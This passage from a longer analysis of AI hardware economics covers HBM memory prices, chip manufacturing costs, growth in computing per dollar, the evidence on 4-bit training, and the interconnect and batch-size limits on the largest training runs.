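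TrendForce forecast in September that the average HBM price would rise 121% in 2027, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). Part of that increase comes from a shift to HBM4, a newer and faster generation, so the forecast overstates the rise for an unchanged product. Samsung reportedly asked for between $4.50 and $5 per gigabit of HBM4, against roughly $1.50 for its current HBM3E (The Tribune, *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, 2026). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the low end is $36 per gigabyte, up from about $12.

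NVIDIA's new Rubin chip has eight HBM4 stacks of 36 GB each, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. NVIDIA sells its chips mainly in racks of 72, which gives the following memory bills:

| Chip | Memory | Price per GB | Memory cost per chip | Memory cost per 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 192 GB HBM3E | $15 (Epoch AI's central value) | $2,900 | $210,000 |
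| B300 | 288 GB HBM3E | $12 (current price) | $3,500 | $250,000 |
| Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | $36 (asked for 2027) | $10,400 | $750,000 |

A Rubin chip would cost around $14,000 to make if it used a more expensive 3 nm wafer at $20,000, 90% of packages worked, and the remaining non-memory costs were about the same as for a B200. That is more than double the cost of a B200, and the memory alone would cost more than making an entire B200. This rough estimate rests on an asking price. *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담* (이, 2026) notes that Samsung and SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, have since settled their 2027 contracts, but neither has disclosed the price increase.

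AMD says it is working out with customers how to share this increase. NVIDIA is honouring the old prices on existing orders, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). But it reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% from early 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). The HBM in a Rubin rack costs about $500,000 more than that in a B300 rack. A 15% price increase would cover the difference on any rack priced above $3.3 million.

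HBM is only part of the memory in a data centre. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash storage together will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total grows by 50%. These figures imply that spending on everything else will fall, from $53 of every $100 spent in 2026 to $48 of the corresponding $150 in 2027. That is hard to believe while AI companies are still competing for chips, buildings and power. Memory's share will probably rise, but to less than 68%.

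### Doing with less memory

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies piled on a base die, and NVIDIA had planned on stacks twelve dies high. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) says the company has reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more stacks of eight, and lists heat, packaging yield and memory supply as considerations. Shorter stacks have higher yields. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer ones.

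Every stack needs a base die whatever its height, so TrendForce expects eight-high memory to cost 10–20% more per gigabit. An eight-high stack, with a third less memory, would therefore be only 20–27% cheaper. At the reported asking price, that would still save $2,000–2,800 on a Rubin chip.

The larger benefit is in the number of chips. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50–60% in 2027, still short of demand. If memory per chip stayed the same, the number of chips could grow no faster. Moving every chip from twelve layers to eight would allow 2.25 to 2.4 times as many chips as the year before. NVIDIA is weighing the same choice for Rubin Ultra, the next version, partly because nobody yet knows how well twelve-high stacks of HBM4E, the following memory generation, will yield. Chips with less memory may have to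 split a model more finely across the cluster and exchange more data, so a lower U could offset some of the gain in N.

The shortage looks likely to last. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The company said on its October earnings call that customers were asking for over twice the HBM it could deliver, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The signed contracts are better evidence than the forecast, because sellers benefit from claiming scarcity during price negotiations and memory shortages have often been followed by gluts.

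### What better yields could still save

If every logic die and every package worked, a B200 would cost about $5,000 to make instead of $6,400. That one-time gain, 1.27 times as many chips per dollar of manufacturing cost, is smaller than one year's improvement in performance per dollar, which Epoch AI measures at 1.49-fold. Raising packaging yield from 79% to the 95–99% of the older process would produce 20–25% more chips from the same amount of memory. TSMC has probably achieved part of that gain already.

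Moving to a new generation also reverses some of the gains manufacturers have made through experience. Rubin's 3 nm wafers cost more than Blackwell's, and each new kind of memory starts with unfamiliar problems. Those problems can be brief, though. SK hynix said on the same call that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised the target, while its HBM3E yield had passed the level it once expected at maturity.

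HBM is getting more expensive even as its yields improve, so production costs cannot be causing the increase. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves plenty of room for prices to fall once supply catches up. The increase may therefore last several years and then reverse, so forecasts should not extend it indefinitely. For training runs on chips bought in 2027, the increase is large enough to cancel several years of savings from better yields.

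## Computing per dollar beyond smaller transistors

Manufacturing cost is only a fraction of what buyers pay for a chip, so forecasters track price-performance, the peak FLOP/s a buyer gets per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI estimates its growth at 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate depends on choices about number format, price and what counts as the product, and other reasonable choices give 30–40%.

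### What the 49% measures

Epoch multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bits used for each number. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2e15 in 8-bit, so both give 1.6e16 bit-operations per second. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits gains nothing on this measure, although its FLOP/s per dollar doubles.

Epoch then divides by what the chip's owner paid. For the last quarter of 2025 it gets these results, relative to an H100:

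| Chip | Price used | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | What customers pay | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | What customers pay | 1.76 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | What customers pay | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's own cost | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | Google's own cost | 5.88 |

The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 that NVIDIA sells with its own CPU. The GB300's lead over the GB200 seems to come entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. Its 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak, compared with four times for the GB200, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Because each 4-bit operation uses a quarter as many bits, the GB300 can do 1.5 times as many bit-operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. Epoch's estimate that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, NVIDIA's 2016 chip, fits the 4-bit peak much better than the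 16-bit one.

The GB300's score would drop from 2.33 to about 1.55 if it were measured at 16 bits. Refitting Epoch's quarterly data with that score lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The 40% figure is better for developers who train in 16 or 8 bits.

Measured computing per dollar also depends on which price is used. According to Epoch, the H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. With inflation included, a dollar spent on the same chip bought about 25% more computing in 2025. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses launch prices, so it misses later price drops.

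Epoch's 49% covers only the chip and the card or module it sits on. In another series, Epoch divides the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes the rest of the server and its links. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives an earlier and much lower Epoch estimate, and Pilz and colleagues found 36% for whole supercomputers. System prices are the safer basis for a training budget. If chips make up 44% of the cost of a run, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, and the other costs per FLOP stay the same, halving the chip cost per FLOP gives only 1.28 times as much compute for the same money.

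Most of the growth in performance per dollar since 2023 came with the switch to Blackwell. Before mid-2024, growth was only 6% a year. Chips bought in 2024 averaged 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more than those bought in 2024. Some of the growth also came from a change in the mix of chips. In the second half of 2024, about a tenth of spending was on the H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market with a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but those sales had stopped by the end of 2025. The data cover three years and only one change of generation, so they are a weak basis for a long forecast.

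### Where a thousandfold gain came from

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the company's K20X of 2012 with the H100. Peak speed rose from 3.9 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion, and he split the gain like this:

| Cause | Factor | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
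| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

Specialised instructions save energy that older chips used for overhead rather than arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does so much arithmetic at once that, in Dally's figures, the overhead falls to 16–22%. Removing the rest would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at most, so today's chips already have most of this gain.

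The trade publication The Next Platform splits the gain described in the same talk differently, with 4× for the number format, 100× for architecture and 2.5× for process. The two versions are compatible. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the number of bits by a factor of four but the work of a multiplication by about sixteen, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. The Next Platform counted only the reduction in bits under number format and put the rest of that saving under architecture.

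The thousandfold figure is for running finished models, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*. Ordinary training can't use sparsity. Without it, the H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 250 times the K20X's rate.

Smaller transistors probably contributed more than the 2.5× Dally attributes to them. The K20X had 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and designers needed the extra transistors for the matrix circuits that carry out the specialised instructions. Even so, Dally's breakdown is hard to reconcile with Asterisk's assumption that chips got faster largely because transistors got smaller.

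### From the H100 to Blackwell

Blackwell is a useful test because NVIDIA gained very little from a new manufacturing process. TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process and Blackwell on 4NP, both refinements of its 5 nm generation.

| | H100 | GB200, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1.7 |
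| Peak in 16 bits | 1e15 FLOP/s | 2.5e15 FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Peak in the narrowest format | 2e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 1e16 FLOP/s (4-bit) | 5 |

The fivefold gain in the last row is the product of a twofold gain from the second die, a 1.25-fold gain in speed per die and a twofold gain from the narrower format. Each die has 30% more transistors than the H100's, which could explain the gain in speed per die without a better design. Power rose 1.7-fold, so 16-bit speed per watt improved only about 1.5-fold.

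A second die does little for price-performance if it doubles the cost. Epoch's scores imply that the GB200 sells for about 1.4 times the price of an H100, but a B200 is estimated to cost about twice as much to manufacture as an H100 ($6,400 versus $3,100). If NVIDIA had raised its price in line with manufacturing cost, performance per dollar would have risen by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.76. The cost figures are rough and come from different analysts, but a good part of Blackwell's gain seems to come from NVIDIA accepting a smaller markup per chip.

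### What goes wrong with fewer bits

Using fewer bits per number saves energy and chip area. In the figures Dally cites, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a fifteenth of the energy and a twelfth of the chip area of a 32-bit one. Halving the bits also lets the same memory and wiring deliver twice as many numbers per second. Each halving has usually doubled the peak speed.

Using fewer bits makes each number less precise. A 4-bit number in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The numbers in a model vary far more than that, so each block of 16 shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to about 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 60, the scale factor is 10 and the smallest nonzero value the block can hold is 5, so a 2 in the same block is rounded to 0.

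NVIDIA handles such outliers with a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block. The transform turns one 60 and fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers of size 15, which fit the format easily. Applying it to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the result unchanged.

Rounding causes a subtler problem by erasing small gradients, the numbers that indicate which way and how far to move each parameter during training. If the nearest available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding always turns a scaled gradient of 0.2 into 0, so the parameter never moves, however often that gradient recurs. Stochastic rounding instead turns it into 0.5 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, which gives the right average but makes each step noisier.

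Some layers need more than 4 bits even with these remedies. NVIDIA found that training diverged (the error shot up instead of falling) when every large matrix multiplication used 4-bit inputs. It therefore recommends keeping up to about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in 8 or 16 bits.

Those layers remove much of the speed-up. If matrix arithmetic takes all the time and 15% of it stays in 16 bits, a run on a GB200 takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the 16-bit time, a speed-up of 2.8 instead of 4. Compared with 8-bit training, the gain is 1.4-fold, or 1.7-fold if the sensitive layers run in 8 bits. A forecaster who raises P fourfold for 4-bit training without lowering U will overstate the compute.

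### How well 4-bit training works

Training in 8 bits is already common, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, so most developers probably already have that doubling. Evidence on 4-bit training is newer. Researchers usually report the gap in loss, a measure of prediction error, between a 4-bit run and a comparable run in a wider format.

For its 2025 paper, NVIDIA trained a model twice, once in 4 bits and once in 8. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest 4-bit run so far, for a model that uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes at medium scale. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) report smaller tests.

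| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end (against 8-bit) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
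| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 6.53%, depending on the recipe |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |

The three shortest tests are weak evidence of stability. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that their 8-billion-parameter model with all its layers in 4 bits diverged only after 300 billion tokens. This weakens the most ambitious result, *Full-Stack FP4*, which also moved attention and the optimiser (the part that updates the parameters) to 4 bits but trained for only 64 billion tokens. Short tests can still expose a bad recipe. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, adding a Hadamard transform to an older 4-bit format cut the gap from 6.53%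 to 2.11%.

The gap seems to shrink as models get larger. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) puts it below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6% for one with 8 billion. The figure for Ultra continues the pattern, but NVIDIA measured it differently. It had no full 16-bit run to compare with, so it took copies of the model at three points in training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits and checked how much the loss improved. This method would not detect damage that takes more than 74 billion tokens to repair.

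Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence, at 8 trillion tokens, came from a separate efficiency measure, adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, and it went away when NVIDIA undid the change. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16 bits did not fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, though the model had already trained on 16 trillion tokens in 4 bits by then. NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model, began the final phase of training early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

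How much a gap in loss matters depends on how much extra compute it takes to close. If, for illustration, ten times the compute lowers loss by 5–10%, closing a gap of 0.4% would take 9–20% more compute. The 1.4- to 1.7-fold speed-up over 8 bits would then leave a net speed-up of about 1.15- to 1.6-fold. Closing a gap of 1.5% would take 38–95% more compute, which could cancel the speed-up.

Training in 4 bits may do less harm than the loss suggests, though. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4 bits scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the version trained in 8 bits, although it scored about three points lower on coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a trial in which NVIDIA switched a 4-bit run to 8 bits near the end. Loss improved, but task scores showed no lasting gain.

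Ultra used about 6 × 5.5e10 × 2e13 = 6.6e24 FLOP, roughly 1/75 of the estimate for Grok 4. Most of the evidence at scale also comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Frontier developers can probably train mostly in 4 bits, but no one has publicly demonstrated this at their scale.

Gains from shorter number formats cannot go on for long. NVIDIA's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in about twelve years, which is three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, hardly enough for a sign and a size. Each halving also saves less, because the scale factors stay the same size and the chip still adds up the products in 32 bits. A forecast can reasonably include one move to 4 bits, and perhaps some gain from using 4 bits in more layers, but it shouldn't assume a further doubling every few years.

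### Supplier margins and custom chips

Buyers could also get more computing per dollar if suppliers kept less of it. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) had revenue of $96.2 billion and production costs of $24.1 billion, a gross margin of 75%. Customers were paying about four dollars for each dollar of cost. The price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, so at constant cost a lower margin would have these effects:

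| Gross margin | Price per dollar of cost | Computing per dollar, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $4.00 | 1.0 |
| 71.5% | $3.51 | 1.14 |
| 60% | $2.50 | 1.6 |
| 50% | $2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0% | $1.00 | 4.0 |

A falling margin helps buyers only if prices fall. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reports that NVIDIA expects its margin to drop from 74.8% to 71–72% next quarter, and that the launch of Rubin slightly reduced margins. Memory is getting more expensive and server prices are reportedly about to rise, so the drop probably reflects higher costs rather than savings for customers. Those costs may also be slow to fall. NVIDIA's supply commitments have reached $390 billion, and the latest increase was mainly for multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

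Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips and paying partners such as Broadcom to supply them. In Epoch's table, Google gets 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from a TPU v6e as a GB300 buyer does, and Amazon gets 1.9 times as much from Trainium2. Avoiding NVIDIA's margin can account for both advantages. If NVIDIA earns its company-wide margin of 75% on the GB200, selling it at cost would raise its performance-per-dollar score from 1.76 to about 7, above either custom chip's. Epoch's prices also leave out what Google and Amazon spend on designing their chips.

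Other developers save less. Those who rent TPUs pay Google's markup on top of its costs, and Google and Broadcom have only recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Even so, the shift to TPUs is large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. As these chips take a bigger share of spending, average performance per dollar will rise, perhaps for several years. Once a company has stopped paying NVIDIA's margin, however, its price-performance grows only as fast as the chips improve.

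### A range for future gains

For planning over about five years, a defensible range for growth in computing per dollar is 20–40% a year, with 30% as the central guess. The top of the range continues the trend since 2023, with the GB300 scored at 16 bits. The bottom assumes that the manufacturing process contributes about 10% a year, the rate implied by Dally's 2.5× over a decade, and that better design adds about as much again. The central guess is at the low end of the measured rates because specialised instructions can add little more and memory prices are holding down computing per dollar. Over five years, computing per dollar would grow 2.5-fold at 20%, 3.7-fold at 30% and 5.4-fold at 40%.

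These rates leave out the move to 4-bit training and any fall in margins, which a forecaster should enter as separate one-time factors. The 4-bit factor is probably between 1.2 and 2, with the higher values for chips like the GB300 that favour the format. A drop in NVIDIA's margin from 75% to 50% would double computing per dollar if production costs stayed the same. Spread over five years, that doubling adds about 15% a year and would lift the central guess to roughly the 49% that Epoch measured.

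## Interconnect and the number of chips that can train one model

Buying more chips increases training compute only if they can work on the same model without spending most of their time waiting for each other. In each training step, the cluster calculates gradients from a batch of text and uses them to update the model's parameters. A chip cannot properly begin the next step until it has the updated parameters, which depend on the calculations of every other chip.

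A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s according to Epoch AI, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 GB, and the gradients and optimiser state raise the total to roughly 6.5 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Developers therefore split both the model and the batch across chips, which then have to exchange data over the interconnect.

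### Four ways to split the work

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) identify four ways to divide training across chips. They argue that there are no others, because each divides a different dimension of the problem.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and calculates gradients on its own share of each batch of text. The copies then average their gradients. If one copy calculates a gradient of 0.2 for a parameter and another calculates 0.4, both need the average, 0.3, before they can update that parameter. In this averaging, called an all-reduce, each chip receives about two numbers for every gradient it holds, first a partial total and then the final one.

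Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer between chips. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. If two chips each compute half of the products, they must add their partial sums to get the entry. This happens several times in every layer, so tensor parallelism needs the fastest links.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. Each group sends the next only the output of its last layer, which is very little data. The drawback is that the last group sits idle until the first results reach it. If there are P groups and the developer splits the batch into m pieces, the idle share of time is (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m). With 16 groups, that is 48% for 16 pieces and 10% for 128. Newer schedules fill the gaps with calculations that can wait, but need about twice the memory.

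Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens. When the shares are unequal, chips with fewer tokens wait for those with more.

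Large runs combine these methods because combining them makes traffic grow more slowly. In a simplified case that counts only network traffic, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a cluster with 16 times as many chips should use four times as much tensor parallelism, twice as much data parallelism and twice as much pipeline parallelism.

### The traffic in one training step

Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model trains on 16,384 H100s with a batch of 16 million tokens. One step requires 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.6e7 = 3.9e19 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers 6.6e18 FLOP/s, so the step takes about 6 seconds.

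If the model is split 128 ways, with tensor parallelism across the 8 chips in a server and pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, the cluster holds 128 copies of the model. Each chip stores 3.2 billion parameters, whose 16-bit gradients take up 6.3 GB. To average these gradients with those from the other copies, each chip exchanges about twice that amount, or 12.5 GB. At 50 GB/s, the speed of an H100's usual network connection, the exchange takes 0.25 seconds, about 4% of the step. Much of it can happen while the chips are still working on other layers.

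The other two methods produce very different amounts of traffic. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. Each copy of the model processes 125,000 tokens per step, and the chips in a server must combine partial results for each token four times in every layer they hold.

| Method | What a chip sends | Amount per chip per step | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
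| Tensor parallelism, 8 ways | Partial results within each layer | 230 GB | 4.5 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism, 16 stages | Outputs for the next group of layers | 1 GB | 0.02 seconds |
| Data parallelism, 128 copies | Gradients | 12.5 GB | 0.25 seconds |

The communication that tensor parallelism requires would take almost as long as the arithmetic if it went over the network, but it takes about half a second over NVLink, the link between the GPUs in a server. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of NVLink-connected chips.

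With 16 times as many chips and the same batch size, the cluster would hold 2,048 copies of the model and the arithmetic would take only 0.37 seconds. Each chip would still need 0.25 seconds to exchange its gradients, because its share of the model would be as large as before. The developer could restore the six-second step by making the batch 16 times as large, but beyond some point larger batches are wasteful.

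### Three tiers of links

The fastest links are the shortest. In a GB200 rack, NVLink connects 72 GPUs, each of which can send 900 GB/s. Datasheets usually list 1,800 GB/s, the sum of both directions. Google's chips connect directly to their neighbours instead of through a central switch. Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, can send about 600 GB/s over these links, which join up to 9,216 chips across many racks. Data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips, so the two designs are hard to compare on speed alone.

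Across a building, GPUs communicate through switches using InfiniBand, a network standard for supercomputers, or a fast version of Ethernet. Each H100 or GB200 typically has a connection of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 50 GB/s, and the GB300 doubles that. Longer cables carry light, so electrical signals have to be converted at each end, usually by a separate plug-in module. NVIDIA and Broadcom have begun building the optics into the switch's own package, and NVIDIA said in 2025 that its version was 3.5 times as power-efficient. That leaves more power for computing but does not by itself give each chip a faster connection.

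Chips at different sites communicate over a few long fibre routes, which they all share. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design with links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) between sites that average about 160,000 GPUs. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but each GPU's share of it would be about 5 GB/s, a tenth of the bandwidth of its connection within the building.

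Links have improved with each generation, but more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the table, bandwidth is per GPU in one direction, and the network figures are for NVIDIA's standard servers or racks.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 1.25e14 | 3.12e14 | 1e15 | 2.5e15 | 20× |
| NVLink | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 6× |
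| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 9× |
| Network connection | 6 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 8× |
| Peak FLOP per byte over the network | 20,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5× |

The last row shows how much arithmetic a chip must do for each byte it sends to avoid being slowed by the network. The GB200 needs 2.5 times as much as the H100 because it computes faster but has the same network connection. The GB300's faster connection lowers the figure to 25,000. NVIDIA announced another doubling of NVLink bandwidth for Rubin but later lowered the specification, according to ServerNews.

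The larger NVLink group partly makes up for the slower growth of the network. A developer can use tensor parallelism across 72 chips instead of 8, so less of the heaviest traffic has to leave the rack. The switches have also kept pace fairly well. Epoch AI found in 2024 that a switch chip's bandwidth was growing 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, about as fast as an AI chip's speed.

### Why the batch can't grow forever

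A gradient is an estimate based on the text in the batch, and a larger batch gives a more accurate one. Up to a point, doubling the batch lets the developer take steps twice as large and finish training in half as many. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more text to the batch saves few steps.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) to describe this:

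Progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + b_noise ÷ b)

Here b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size, which depends on how noisy the gradients are. At b = b_noise, a step makes half the maximum progress, and each token contributes half as much as it would in a very small batch. At ten times that size, a step makes 91% of the maximum progress, but each token contributes only 9% as much as in a very small batch. Measured utilisation does not show this waste, because the chips are busy the whole time. A forecaster who assumes very large clusters should therefore check the implied batch size as well as the utilisation.

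The critical batch size increases as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors takes more examples. How fast it increases is the main uncertainty about the limits to scaling. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so 1,000 times the compute allows a batch about three times as large. They also consider an estimate from the Chinese developer DeepSeek of about ten times. Epoch AI's study of training across sites relies on newer work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in which the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. If developers scale up parameters and tokens equally, that implies a batch 5.6 times as large for the same increase in compute.

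### The limits at 2e28 and 2e31 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation of the largest possible training runs. It searches for the best way to divide a model across a given number of GPUs and calculates how long the run would take. The main assumptions are:

- The run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be the most efficient ratio.
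- The cluster consists of eight-GPU servers with NVLink inside and InfiniBand between them.
- For their simplified formulas, a batch is about 4 million tokens and the model has about 100 layers.
- No chip ever fails.

When a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, is trained on H100s, efficiency starts to fall at about 2e28 FLOP, defined as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit for A100s is higher, at 3e28 FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its links.

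The cause is the size of the square block of weights each server holds. For a block d numbers wide, the server's arithmetic per token grows with d squared but the data it exchanges grows only with d, so larger blocks need less communication per calculation. An H100 server needs a block about 26,400 numbers wide for its arithmetic to take as long as its communication. Splitting each copy of the model across more servers makes the blocks smaller, and using more copies gives each one less of the batch. By the simplified formula, the limit of 2e28 FLOP corresponds to about 2.5 million H100s training a model with 13 trillion parameters, if all the chips ran close to peak speed.

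Beyond that point, utilisation falls gradually. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would run at 46–56% of the earlier utilisation and do about five times as much work.

The second limit is firmer, because communication and the start of a calculation each take a few microseconds, however little data is involved. The simplified model has 100 blocks with two matrix multiplications each, and every step goes through them forwards and backwards, which makes 400 operations in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months, or 8.6e15 tokens at 4 million tokens per step. A model sized to match that much data has 4.3e14 parameters, so the largest possible run is 6 × 4.3e14 × 8.6e15 = 2e31 FLOP. Adding chips cannot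 make a three-month run larger than this, a limit that Epoch AI calls a "latency wall" in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Largest efficient run, dense model |
|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2e28 FLOP |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP |
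| H100 servers, batch size growing at DeepSeek's rate | 3e33 FLOP |

Larger batches raise the limit on run size more than any of the hardware improvements. In the simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch ten times as large allows a run 100 times as large. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance they would lose.

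The 4-million-token batch looks too small for current models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, which alone would raise the formula's limit about 250-fold. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 18 times as many total parameters as it uses per token, and the formula divides the limit by that ratio. The net gain is about 14-fold, which would raise the limit from 2e28 to about 3e29 FLOP.

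Newer hardware also helps. Treating a rack of 72 GB200s as a single very fast chip in the same formula gives a rough estimate of 2e29 FLOP, ten times the figure for H100 servers. The gains from larger batches and newer racks may not multiply fully, because latency starts to reduce utilisation at around 3e30 FLOP unless batches grow too.

Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, one-fortieth of the original limit. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from July 2025, it will reach 2e28 FLOP in late 2027 and 2e29 in early 2029. Links within a site are therefore unlikely to stop growth this decade, but they could lower utilisation in the largest runs. Money may run out first, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024.

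### Training across several sites

Companies have a strong reason to spread a training run over several sites, since it is much easier to find a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites than several gigawatts at one. To work out what this would involve for a ten-gigawatt cluster, Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near every one, joined by 4,800 km of fibre.

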